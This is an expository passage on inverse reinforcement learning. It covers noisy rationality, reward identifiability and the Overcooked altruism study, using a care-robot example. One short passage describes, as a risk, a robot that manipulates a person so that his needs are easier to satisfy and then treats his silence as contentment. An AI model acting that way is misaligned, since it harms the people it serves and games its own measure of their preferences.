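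With $\beta = 2$, a neighbour with $w = 0.8$ helps 77% of the time and one with $w = 0.2$ helps 23% of the time. One act of help is therefore 3.3 times as likely from the more caring neighbour, and it raises the probability that $w = 0.8$ from 0.5 to 0.77. Each further act multiplies the odds by 3.3 again, so after three acts in a row they are about 37 to 1, a probability of 0.97.

With $\beta = 0.5$, the two kinds of neighbour help 57% and 43% of the time. Each act multiplies the odds by 1.35, so three acts raise the probability to 0.71, and the robot would need to see twelve to reach 0.97. In this example each act multiplies the odds by $e^{0.6\beta}$, so the robot needs to see four times as many acts to learn as much about someone a quarter as reliable.

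The robot's assumption about human reliability thus determines how fast it learns, and a wrong assumption can make it confident too early. If the neighbour really has $w = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, she will help on all three occasions in about one set of three out of 13. After seeing this, a robot that assumes $\beta = 2$ would be 97% sure that she cares a great deal about the old man.

The assumed $\beta$ can also change what the robot concludes in the long run. If the neighbour helps on four occasions out of five and the robot may choose any value of $w$, the one that predicts this rate exactly is

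$$w = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\ln 4}{2\beta}.$$

This gives 0.85 if $\beta = 2$ and 1.89 if $\beta = 0.5$, which would mean that she cares nearly twice as much about his welfare as about her own. Someone who chooses almost at random would help that often only if she had a strong preference for helping. The same calculation gives a neighbour who helps one time in five a weight of 0.15 if $\beta = 2$ and $-0.89$ if $\beta = 0.5$. Depending on which $\beta$ it assumes, the robot would conclude from the same refusals that she is a bit selfish or that she wishes him harm.

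The result also depends on the prior. If the robot started out thinking that $w = 0.2$ was nine times as likely as $w = 0.8$, three acts of help at $\beta = 2$ would raise the probability of $w = 0.8$ to 0.80 instead of 0.97. Ramachandran and Amir suggest fitting the prior to the problem. For example, the prior can favour rewards close to zero when few things are likely to matter. They also prove that, if the person never errs and the learner knows the whole policy, the 2000 algorithm gives the single most probable answer under one such prior. The algorithm therefore already included an assumption about what people value, although nobody had written it as a probability.

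### Matching whole paths

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published by Brian Ziebart and colleagues in 2008, applied a similar idea to whole sequences of actions, with noisy and imperfect data on driving in mind. It addressed a gap in the 2004 method, which is that quite different policies can produce the same feature totals. One of them might, say, always take the left-hand corridor for no reason at all. The maximum-entropy method chooses the probabilities that match the observed totals and are otherwise as random as possible. In a setting where actions have predictable results, the probability of a path $\xi$ is

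$$P(\xi \mid w) = \frac{e^{\,w\cdot\phi(\xi)}}{Z(w)},$$

where $\phi(\xi)$ is the path's feature totals and $Z(w)$ is the sum of $e^{\,w\cdot\phi}$ over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. There is no separate $\beta$, because making all the weights larger has the same effect as making the person more reliable.

To revise its weights, the learner takes the total it observed for each feature, subtracts the total its current weights predict, and moves that feature's weight in the direction of the difference. If the daughter leaves possible falls unchecked for less time than predicted, the learner raises the penalty on unchecked falls. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses the same formula and update.

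### When people err in a consistent direction

Noisy rationality covers random slips, but many human failings are systematic. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. One of their learners received her choices day by day and modelled her as rational apart from random noise. After six days it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task, since a rational person would do it on the first day or never. When she did it, the learner's estimate went back to roughly where it had started, because the whole sequence fit its model only if she chose more or less at random.

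The other learner allowed for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to immediate costs, as procrastinators do, and it never became confident that she didn't care. Both learners estimated $\beta$, which describes how noisy her choices were, from the data, but this did not prevent the first learner's mistake. A care robot would face the same problem with an old man who keeps putting off a call to his doctor.

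### Learning from the state of a room

A robot may be able to learn something about people's preferences before it has watched anyone. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that people have already arranged the places they live in to suit themselves. If a fragile vase stands unbroken in the middle of a busy room, the people who use the room have probably been walking around it.

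Their algorithm considers a possible reward function and works through the histories that could have led to the present room if a noisily rational person with that reward had been acting in it. It adds up the probabilities of those histories and adjusts the weights to make the room as it stands as likely as possible:

$$P(\text{room} \mid w) = \sum_{\text{histories}} P(\text{history, room} \mid w)$$

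Shah and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds where a simulated person called Alice had been acting before the robot arrived. Told only to reach a door, the robot went around the vase. It also went around a toy train that moved along a track. A rival method that penalised any change to the room made the robot step on the train immediately, because a broken train stops moving and so causes no further change. In another world, the robot had no task, but a basket that had started out empty held two apples. The robot inferred that Alice wanted apples and went to pick more.

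The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would sensibly have taken. She had never had a chance to break it, so the intact vase was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked over it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then had to consider routes that would have taken her past the vase.

The results also depend on how long the robot assumes people have been living there. If Alice has collected two apples in a few minutes, she probably wants apples, but if she has had all day, she probably doesn't. Overestimating the time hurts less when the robot is inferring what to avoid, because a vase that has survived longer is better evidence that someone has been careful.

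Shah and colleagues call some of their assumptions unrealistic. The robot had an exact model of how its world worked, and people had written its features by hand. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) describes a follow-up in a more complicated simulation, where an algorithm learned to balance a two-legged virtual "Cheetah" on its front leg from a single state in which the Cheetah was already balancing.

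A weekly pill box in the old man's flat with every compartment empty up to today would be good evidence that somebody there cares about tablets. The newspapers on the floor are harder to deal with, because the method tends to favour leaving a room as it is. A robot told to tidy would have to weigh that instruction against evidence that the man doesn't mind them there. Shah and colleagues add the reward for the instructed task to the reward inferred from the room, using a hand-tuned weight, and suggest that the robot might do better to ask. A room is also probably better evidence of what its occupants want to keep intact than of whose needs come first, because the bathroom looks much the same whether or not the daughter made her father wait for his tablet.

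### Rules that people never break

Some priorities look more like prohibitions than weights. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a simple reward plus a few hard constraints often describes behaviour more concisely than a complicated reward. Their algorithm looks for things that people would be expected to do but never do.

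Suppose the daughter walks from the front door to the kitchen on ten nights. The robot knows that people like short walks, so it expects her to go through her father's bedroom 80% of the time, along the hall 19% of the time and over the balcony 1% of the time. She takes the hall every night. The chance of that is about one in 16 million. If the bedroom is off limits at night, the expected share for the hall rises to 95%, and the chance that she takes it on all ten nights rises to 60%. If only the balcony is off limits, that chance is still about one in 15 million. The bedroom ban explains her choices far better, so the algorithm adds it first.

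As *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, the procedure starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the probability of the observed behaviour. Without a stopping rule, it would forbid everything it had never seen anyone do. Banning the balcony as well, for example, would raise the probability from 60% to 100%, although the daughter may have nothing against balconies. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual remedy, a setting that trades off a better fit against the number of constraints, so whoever chooses the setting decides how much evidence it takes to establish a prohibition.

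*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour, so constraint inference methods generally assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that fits. This assumption is reasonable for a person walking around an obstacle, a case that Scobee and Sastry tested. But a household robot using these methods would have to know most of what people want before it could learn what they refuse to do to get it.

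### Recovering a ranked order

A constraint is a simple kind of ranking, in which other goals count only once the constraint is satisfied. A machine can also infer a fuller ranking, at least from choices between pairs of options. Earlier algorithms took a list of attributes and worked out the order in which a person compares them. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) introduced LORI, a method that learns the reward functions as well as their order.

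LORI gives each reward function $r_i$ a tolerance $\varepsilon_i$, below which a difference tends not to count. The probability that someone prefers $x$ to $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} P(x \text{ clearly better on } r_i)\prod_{j<i} P(\text{no clear difference on } r_j).$$

The model compares options by the top-ranked reward and moves down to the next reward if there is no clear difference. This can produce circular preferences, like those among the three mopping plans. Such preferences were a defect in a robot's own rules, but they can be an advantage in a model of human choices, because people may choose that way and no single reward function could reproduce it.

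Hüyük and colleagues first tried LORI on simulated cancer treatment, where the first priority was to keep a patient's white blood cell count up and the second was to shrink the tumour. After training on 1,000 comparisons between courses of treatment, LORI correctly predicted 92.4% of new ones, against 89.1% for a similar method with only one reward function. The test suited LORI because the comparisons came from a two-level ranking of the kind it is designed to find.

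The researchers then applied LORI to real decisions about who received donated livers in the United States in 2019. They counted each transplant as a preference for the recipient over everyone else who was waiting, which gave about 2.45 million comparisons. They described each patient by need (how long the patient would survive without a transplant) and benefit (how many days the transplant would add). The single-reward method produced a fixed exchange rate, at which about 104 extra days of benefit would outweigh a 65-day gap in need. In LORI's results, need came first. When two patients' needs differed by more than 65 days, practically no amount of benefit could make up for it, but when the gap was smaller, benefit could decide.

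This fits how the system works, since it offers livers to patients according to how sick they are, and clinicians then decide whether to accept the organ or wait for one that would benefit their patient more. The ranking therefore describes the two-stage system as a whole and may not be the ranking of any individual clinician. The result also depended partly on the researchers, who chose need and benefit as the two features and set LORI to look for two reward functions.

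A learner with only one reward function cannot represent a strict ranking of two continuous quantities. Every level of need would require its own stretch of the reward scale, and a single scale doesn't have room for that many. But as with hand-written rules, a large enough weight produces the same choices as a ranking unless a small difference in the more important consideration is set against a very large difference in the less important one. Millions of liver comparisons include many such cases, but the daughter may never have to choose between a one-in-a-million chance of a fall and a tablet that is already a day late. Until she does, the robot can't tell whether she ranks preventing falls strictly above giving tablets on time or just gives falls a very large weight.

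## Why behaviour alone does not determine what people value

If the robot recorded enough evenings, it might eventually learn how the daughter chooses between a tiny chance of a fall and a very late tablet. But even a record of every choice she ever made would leave other questions about her values open. A reward function is identifiable if the robot could single it out by collecting enough of the observations available to it. Behaviour alone is hardly ever enough for this, though some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless.

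### Many rewards for one behaviour

The 2000 paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* names this problem degeneracy. If a person never errs, a reward function $R$ explains her behaviour $\pi$ whenever the action she takes is worth at least as much as every alternative:

$$Q_R(s,\pi(s)) \ge Q_R(s,a)\quad\text{for every situation } s \text{ and action } a.$$

If $R$ is zero everywhere, both sides of the condition are zero, so it holds for any behaviour. The daughter could therefore care about nothing, whether she runs to the bathroom or stays on the sofa.

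The 2000 paper deals with this by choosing a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, but it also assumes that people clearly prefer what they choose. If the daughter found it hard to choose between the thud and the pill box, the method would still favour an explanation in which the choice was easy.

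Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to all of them, also does not change her choices. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats this sort of ambiguity as unavoidable but fairly superficial, since it concerns how one writes the preferences down.

### Changes that cancel out

Some less obvious changes to a reward function never alter the best behaviour either. Potential shaping gives each situation $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$ and changes the reward to

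$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Whatever the new terms add on entering a situation, they take away again at the next step, so over the whole future only the first one survives:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The daughter can't change where she started, so her best course of action is the same as before.

For example, let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let $\Phi$ be 10 when she is in the bathroom and 0 elsewhere. The new reward function gives her 9 extra points for going in, takes away 1 for each step she stays and takes away 10 when she leaves. If she stays for one step, the discounted total is $9 - 0.9 \times 1 - 0.81 \times 10 = 0$. Anyone who took these numbers as a description of her feelings would think that she likes entering bathrooms and dislikes leaving them. But a robot that used the function only to plan would plan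 just as well, because potential shaping preserves the best behaviour in every environment.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly which changes to a reward function cannot be detected from each type of data. If a person never errs, the robot cannot detect any change that leaves her best actions the same. It learns more from someone who follows the noisy-rationality model with a known β, because how often she makes a mistake shows how much worse it is for her than her best action.

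Potential shaping remains undetectable even then. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) covers the same limit and a standard way round it from economics, which is to assume that the reward for one action is already known in every situation. In the flat, the seemingly natural choice of assigning zero reward to doing nothing would fix the immediate reward for leaving a man on the floor at zero, which is one of the things the robot was supposed to find out.

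### Gambles, and a second flat

Behaviour also reveals only the average reward of a gamble, not the value of each outcome. Suppose the robot has worked out, from how reliably the daughter checks on thuds, that checking is worth 5 points to her on average, and that 5% of thuds are falls. Perhaps finding her father on the floor, where she can help him, is worth 100 to her and finding a shampoo bottle is worth 0. But she could also hate finding him, at -90, and enjoy picking up bottles, at 10, because $0.05 \times (-90) + 0.95 \times 10$ is also 5. Her actions after she opens the door don't show which is true, because by then she has already received the reward for what she found.

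In this flat, both versions lead the robot to check. In the flat of a frailer man, where half of all thuds are falls, checking would be worth 50 points on the first version and −40 on the second, so a robot that had wrongly learned the second would stay away. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the data do not determine such averages, the learned reward is practically unconstrained wherever actions have different consequences in the new environment. Their proof relies on a reward that can depend on what happens after an action, written $R(s,a,s')$.

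One remedy is to watch the daughter in both flats. If checking is worth 5 to her in one and 50 in the other, the two equations have only one solution for the two unknowns, 100 and 0. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability* shows that if the person acts optimally in every environment, a learner can remove this sort of ambiguity by choosing the right environments, and sometimes needs only a few. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that for noisily rational people, two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant.

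The daughter must have the same values in both flats, though, and must know how likely a fall is in each. If she thinks falls are as rare in the second flat as in the first, the robot's second equation is wrong. The robot could instead watch different people. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions for recovering a reward from several experts who share it, but a daughter, a neighbour and a paid carer probably don't care about the old man equally.

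The robot may also change the behaviour it is learning from. Once it reliably answers thuds, the daughter may stop getting up, and a robot that ignored its own influence would conclude that she had stopped caring. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies agents who respond to one another. It shows that the exact reward can be impossible to recover from a fixed pair of policies, so its goal is to find a reward that produces roughly the same responses. In some games, even this is impossible beyond a certain accuracy.

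Many applications don't need the true reward. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published use of IRL, in which Google Maps inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16% to 24%. For recommending routes, it doesn't matter which of several reward functions the system learned if they all recommend the same roads.

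### When the robot doesn't know how rational people are

So far the robot has known how people's values turn into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair $(p,R)$, where $R$ is her reward function and $p$, the planner, is everything that turns it into behaviour, including her biases and mistakes. The robot sees only the resulting behaviour, $p(R) = \pi$.

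Any reward function can then explain any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores $R$ and produces $\pi$. Even a robot that knew what the daughter would do in every situation couldn't rule out a single set of values. Whatever it did on her behalf would be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake, according to some reward function consistent with everything it knew.

One explanation that fits the daughter's behaviour reverses her values. If her real pair is $(p,R)$, someone with the values $-R$ who always pursues the opposite of what she values behaves identically. The noisy-rationality model can represent this kind of behaviour if β is allowed to be negative, which means that the person tends to choose the options she values less.

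Take the neighbour who may carry the old man's shopping, for whom helping is worth $-1 + 2w$. As before, $w$ is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, but now β is also +2 or −2 with equal probability. The chance that she helps is:

| Weight on his welfare | β = +2 | β = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| $w = 0.8$ | 77% | 23% |
| $w = 0.2$ | 23% | 77% |

If the robot sees her help,

$$P(w=0.8 \mid \text{help}) = \frac{0.77+0.23}{0.77+0.23+0.23+0.77} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

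The robot has learned nothing about how much she cares, whereas the same act raised the probability that she cares to 0.77 when the robot knew that β was 2. Seeing her repeat the act doesn't help, because after three acts the robot is 97% sure that she either cares and acts on it or doesn't care and acts perversely, but it still considers the two equally likely.

This tie depends partly on the numbers chosen. On an errand that reduces her comfort by only 0.2 units, helping is worth 1.4 to the more caring neighbour and 0.2 to the other, so the two values are no longer equal and opposite. Three acts of help on such errands would raise the probability of $w = 0.8$ to 0.75. But the robot has considered only people who like their own comfort. If it also allows for a neighbour who values her own discomfort and his misfortune exactly as much as the caring one values the reverse, then with β = −2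 this neighbour behaves just like the caring one on every possible errand. Watching in more environments, which resolved the shampoo-bottle problem, therefore cannot help the robot distinguish between them.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

The perverse neighbour is hardly a more complicated explanation than the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. To turn the sensible explanation into the perverse one, a programmer only has to add a minus sign to the values and another to the planner, so the two programs are almost equally long.

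Other absurd explanations may be even shorter, such as that the neighbour cares about nothing and acts by rote, or that at every moment she wants only to do exactly what she is doing. Either can be written by adding a few lines of code to a full description of her behaviour. A sensible explanation also has to specify her biases precisely. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of human irrationality would need thousands of such details, so a learner that favours short explanations would favour the absurd ones.

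"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are short when written as programs. It only argues that sensible ones are long, since nobody has a formal definition of "sensible". The results also depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation takes a single character, but they would have to know that explanation first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help much either, because an absurd explanation that just reproduces the behaviour by rote takes about as long to run as the behaviour itself.

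Looking inside a person might help show what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and have worked out from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his cards are better. If Alice were a computer program, an observer who knew what its variables stood for could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. With a human Alice, most people would watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but only because observers already assume a great deal about what people are like.

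### What an assumption about rationality buys

People assume a lot about one another, and they often agree about who wants what. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone, and that a machine would need some too. They call these normative assumptions.

Even a modest assumption about β helps a good deal. Suppose the robot starts out 90% sure that the neighbour acts on her values (β = +2) rather than against them (β = −2). One act of help on the original errand raises the probability that she is kind ($w = 0.8$) from 0.5 to 0.71, and three raise it to 0.88. However many more times she helps on such errands, the probability never exceeds 0.9, the robot's initial confidence that she acts on her values.

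If the robot assumes that β is positive, it can infer the direction of her preferences but not which of her choices were lapses. It still needs a behavioural model, a formula linking what people value to what they do, and no simple formula describes real people accurately. For instance, people procrastinate and often avoid risk, and most IRL methods account for neither.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) say they think it will never be realistic to remove all errors from a model of human choice, except perhaps in very narrow domains. They therefore ask whether a slightly wrong model leads to slightly wrong values or badly wrong ones, and derive exact conditions under which the standard models tolerate an error. Earlier experiments by Chan and others (2021), which they cite, give some grounds for optimism. These found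 that a wrong model can produce large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves.

Skalse and Abate report that a 2019 attempt by Shah and others to learn the behavioural model from data met significant practical difficulties. If a machine learns both the model and the values from the same behaviour, it cannot distinguish a person who pursues certain values from one who holds the opposite values and consistently acts against them.

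### Wrong options, wrong beliefs and missing features

A robot can also be wrong about what a person was able to do. If the daughter finds her father on the floor and calls a neighbour instead of lifting him, a robot that wrongly assumes she is strong enough to lift him may infer that she would rather not touch him. Freedman and others, whom Skalse and Abate also cite, showed in 2020 that mistakes about the available options can sometimes be catastrophic for the inference.

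People's beliefs also make it hard to infer their values from their behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed would conclude that they wanted a walk rather than a drink. If the daughter often gives the tablet two hours late, she may not care much about her father's blood pressure, or she may think that the timing doesn't matter. An explanation from the pharmacist would change her behaviour only in the second case, so a robot has to know which it is to predict what she will do next. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the theory to agents whose beliefs about the world are only partly revealed by their behaviour, and works out which actions remain possible when circumstances change.

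Behaviour can also depend on considerations that the robot cannot represent. Suppose the neighbour's weight on the old man's welfare is only 0.2, but she gets 1.2 units of satisfaction from the daughter's approval when the daughter is watching. Helping is then worth $-1 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 0.6$ to her, the same as for a neighbour with $w = 0.8$. A robot with no feature for an audience would conclude that she cares a great deal about his welfare, and would expect her to help 77% of the time when the daughter is away, rather than the correct 23%.

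A missing feature can also look like a mistake. Economists who infer preferences from choices usually attribute apparent randomness to things that people respond to but the observer can't see. Machine-learning researchers often treat the same randomness as part of how people choose. Kang proves that the standard versions of these two models predict exactly the same behaviour, so no recording could show which is right. But the robot may need to do opposite things depending on which is right. If the daughter doesn't give her father his tablet one evening, a robot that assumes she made a mistake might offer it to him. If she skipped it because he was dizzy, taking it could make him worse.

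Testing how well the robot predicts what people do would catch some of these errors, such as the neighbour's need for an audience, but not all. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal but gets a few details of the plan wrong may score lower, so the more accurate predictor could be the worse account of what the person wants.

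### What speech can add

The robot might also use what people say. Suppose it initially considers the neighbour's β equally likely to be +2 or −2, and she remarks that she is fond of the old man. If the robot assumes that such remarks are true 80% of the time, whatever the speaker's β, the probability that $w = 0.8$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If it has also seen her help three times, it becomes about 78% sure that her β is positive. The robot can now use her remark to interpret her actions, which it could not have learned to do by watching more of them.

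The improvement comes from the assumption about her honesty. If the robot treated her remarks as equally likely to be true or false, it would learn nothing from them. It can't check the assumption about honesty using only her remarks and actions unless it assumes something else.

Judgements about examples can be especially informative. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who chooses which of two short stretches of behaviour is better. In theory, enough of these comparisons determine the reward for everything that can happen, without the ambiguity from potential shaping. This requires unlimited data, comparisons of arbitrary fragments and choices that follow the noisy-rationality formula exactly. The noise is necessary because someone who always picked the better stretch would never show how much better it was.

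People's reports of their own values are also unreliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which the order of the questions changed what people said about their values, and others in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. A robot that treated each answer as final might therefore attribute to a person a value that came from how the question was asked. A robot has more control over its evidence if it can choose its questions or ask for a demonstration, but *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that even with a cooperative human, a single environment can leave the reward unidentified.

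### From what people do to what they ought to do

People often act against values they sincerely hold, as when they procrastinate. If an old man wants to stay strong enough to live at home but skips his exercises every morning, a robot that learned only from what he does in the mornings would stop reminding him, and this might be mistaken for respecting his preferences.

A robot that knew the old man's goal could go wrong in the other direction. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine that maximises a person's inferred reward can benefit from taking over the person's behaviour, especially if it considers the person irrational. It might also do this to make the person easier to please. A mild version already exists in advertising, where a system shows people manipulative adverts and then infers from their purchases that they like the product. A household robot that kept the old man in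 front of the television until he stopped asking for anything could record his silence as contentment.

Learning from a group adds the problem that common behaviour may be bad behaviour. Suppose a robot watches a care home where the staff go first to the residents who ring their bells most often. With a perfect behavioural model and unlimited recordings, the robot could learn exactly how much weight the staff give to the bell, but that would not show that quiet residents ought to wait. Similarly, someone could accept the ranking that LORI inferred from liver transplants as a description of what the American system did in 2019 and still argue for a different ranking.

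Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result to the philosopher David Hume's argument that statements about what is don't imply anything about what ought to be without further premises. In their formal version, the "ought" is the person's own reward function. A robot in a care home would need a further premise even if it knew everyone's reward function, because the staff, the residents and their families want different things, and their behaviour doesn't determine how to weigh those wants against one another. A learner that pools everyone's recordings into one reward function still weighs them, usually by giving the most influence to whoever appears in the most recordings.

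## Experiments in learning altruism and norms by watching people

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI agent would learn a group's typical level of altruism from recordings of its members playing a video game. They studied two groups of Americans and pooled the recordings within each group. According to a University of Washington news release, they were inspired by an earlier study of altruism in 19-month-olds from different cultural backgrounds.

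### An onion for the other cook

The researchers recruited 300 US adults online, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino, and had them play a simplified version of *Overcooked*. Two cooks work in adjacent kitchens, and each earns 10 points for every onion soup they deliver in a 60-second round. A soup takes three onions. The cook on the left has onions close to the stove, while the cook on the right has to walk a long way for them. The left-hand cook can help by putting an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, but this takes time away from making soup.

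Every participant played the first round on the left. Participants didn't know that the other cook was a computer program. It called for help whenever it walked past the bridge empty-handed. Latino participants gave away an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants gave away 0.14. A gap of this size would be very unlikely if the two populations gave at the same average rate (p < 0.001).

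In the second round, everyone moved to the harder kitchen, and a randomly chosen half played with a program that left onions on the bridge for them. When everyone returned to the left-hand kitchen for the third round, the people who had received help gave away about twice as many onions per soup as before, while the others' giving hardly changed.

### From recordings to rewards

The AI agents learned only from the first round. Oliveira and colleagues cut the recordings into traces, each starting when a participant picks up an onion and ending when they put it on the bridge or in their own pot. This gave 2,958 traces, of which 476 ended in a gift. The researchers trained one agent on the Latino participants' traces and another on the White participants'. For comparison, they trained a third only on traces that ended in a gift and a fourth only on traces that didn't.

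The learner receives 18 numbers about each moment of play. Fourteen describe the cook's position and direction, and whether the cook is on the shortest route to the stove with an onion. The other four record whether there is an onion on the bridge, whether there are onions in the pot, whether the cook is holding an onion and whether the other cook is. A small neural network turns the 18 numbers into a reward.

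Training uses the maximum-entropy method, with the network in place of a weighted sum of features. For example, if people leave onions on the bridge more often than the agent does, training raises the reward for having an onion there.

To measure an agent's altruism, Oliveira and colleagues rescaled its rewards to run from 0 to 1 and calculated a sharing ratio:

$$\text{sharing ratio} = \frac{\text{average reward per step on the way to the bridge}}{\text{average reward per step on the way to one's own pot}}.$$

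For example, if the steps of a typical gift earned 0.6 each and the steps of cooking earned 0.8, the ratio would be 0.75. The agent trained on Latino participants had a higher ratio than the one trained on White participants, and both ratios fell between those of the two comparison agents. Even the agent that had never seen a gift had a ratio above zero, because some rewarded steps, such as holding an onion, are part of both giving and cooking.

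The paper's main comparison for the game uses the sharing ratio, which is a ratio of rewards, not a count of onions. According to the University of Washington's release, however, the agent trained on Latino data gave away more onions. The ratio also averages over steps, so a gift that takes ten steps can score the same as one that takes five, even though giving was a sacrifice because of the time it took.

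The experiment passes one test of whether a machine has learned a preference or had it built in. The same features and training method produced a low ratio from people's selfish moves and a high one from their generous moves, so the researchers had not fixed the result in advance. But their choice of features shaped what the machine could learn. They included two of the 18 numbers, for the onion on the bridge and the onion in the other cook's hands, because they knew the game was about sharing, and they fine-tuned the list of features partly according to how training went.

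### New kitchens and a money task

To test whether the learned rewards carried over to new situations, Oliveira and colleagues rearranged the kitchen in six ways and applied the same reward functions without further training. Giving an onion away took fewer steps than cooking with it in three of the new layouts, more in two, and about the same number in one. The agent trained on Latino participants had the higher sharing ratio in all six.

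This is decent evidence that the rewards don't depend on one floor plan. It's weaker evidence of a difference between the agents, because the same two reward functions produced all six results, and a fluke in training would have affected the results in every layout. The 300 participants had also played only in the original kitchen, so nobody knows whether people from the two groups would have shared at those rates in the other layouts.

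The second test replaced onions with money. An agent starts with 5 units and a poorer partner starts with 2. Both lose 1 or 2 units at each step. Every 6 to 10 steps, the agent receives 5, 10 or 15 units and the partner receives 2, so the agent roughly breaks even over time while the partner keeps running out. At each step, the agent can keep its money or donate 1 unit.

Each agent received a reward of 1 whenever it had any money, a smaller reward whenever its partner did, and a penalty of 1 for running out. The smaller reward was 0.27 for the agent trained on Latino participants and 0.08 for the one trained on White participants. The agents learned by trial and error, over 100,000 episodes, to maximize their total reward. The agent trained on Latino participants donated more often, and still did when the researchers made the episodes longer or changed how often the larger expense came up.

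This result is unsurprising. An agent without money misses a reward of 1 and pays a penalty of 1, so it is 2 points worse off. If a donated unit keeps the partner solvent for one more step, then (roughly, and ignoring later effects) donating is worthwhile for the first agent when the chance that it will itself miss that unit for a step is below 0.27/2, or 13.5%. For the other agent, the limit is 4%. With those two numbers put into the money task, the agent with the larger number is practically certain to be more generous.

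Oliveira and colleagues report that they matched the features by hand. They treated "other agent has onion" as a case of "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" as a case of "I have the resource". Someone else might have matched "I have the resource" with "agent has onion", which was also on the list and seems closer in meaning. The researchers acknowledge that hand-crafted features can introduce bias, and they leave learning features that generalise to future research.

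The number for the other cook's onion has a further problem. Each trace ends when the gift reaches the bridge, before the other cook can pick it up, so any onion the other cook holds during a trace must have come from an earlier gift or from that cook's own distant store. More generous players would have given more earlier gifts, so the number may still reflect generosity, but only indirectly, and the whole money task depends on it.

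### Is an average a group's value?

The two groups differ little compared with the variation within each. Their averages were only 0.10 apart, while the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary around their group's average, was 0.28 for the Latino participants and 0.21 for the White participants. By these figures, group membership accounts for about 4% of the variation in sharing between individuals. Because nobody can give away fewer than zero onions, standard deviations larger than the averages also imply that many people gave away little or nothing and some gave away a lot. A robot that assumed a value of 0.24 for a particular Latino man would probably be wrong about him, and would do only slightly better than if it had ignored his background.

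The White group also had a higher share of women (78%) than the Latino group (52%), and men shared more than women in the first round. Oliveira and colleagues report that the gender effect was twice as large as the cultural one. When they controlled for gender, age and politics, the Latino group still shared significantly more, but the agents learned from the unadjusted recordings. What the "White" agent learned may therefore partly reflect the fact that most of the people in its recordings were women.

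Pooling the traces also gives more influence to people who moved more onions. Participants put 2,482 onions in their own pots, enough for about 827 soups, and gave away 476. That is more than half an onion per soup, about three times the average participant's rate. Both figures can be correct, because an average of individual rates counts everyone equally and can't easily include someone who gave away onions but delivered no soup. But the agents may have learned from a rather different mix of behaviour than the averages suggest.

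The researchers report statistical tests of the gap between the groups of people, but none for the gap between the trained agents. They trained only one reward function on each set of recordings, so there is no way to tell how much the results would change with different participants or a different random starting point for the network. They show how much donations varied across 100 episodes of the money task, but that variation comes from random salaries and expenses, since the reward functions stay the same throughout. One could test the agents' gap by repeatedly shuffling the group labels among the 300 participants and training a new pair of agents, then counting how often a gap at least as large appears by chance.

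Even if the agents do differ, "value" may be the wrong word for the difference. One minute of help from a stranger doubled people's sharing, but none of the 18 features records whether the other cook has helped before. The learned reward function can therefore describe how generous people were on first meeting someone, but not their tendency to return favours.

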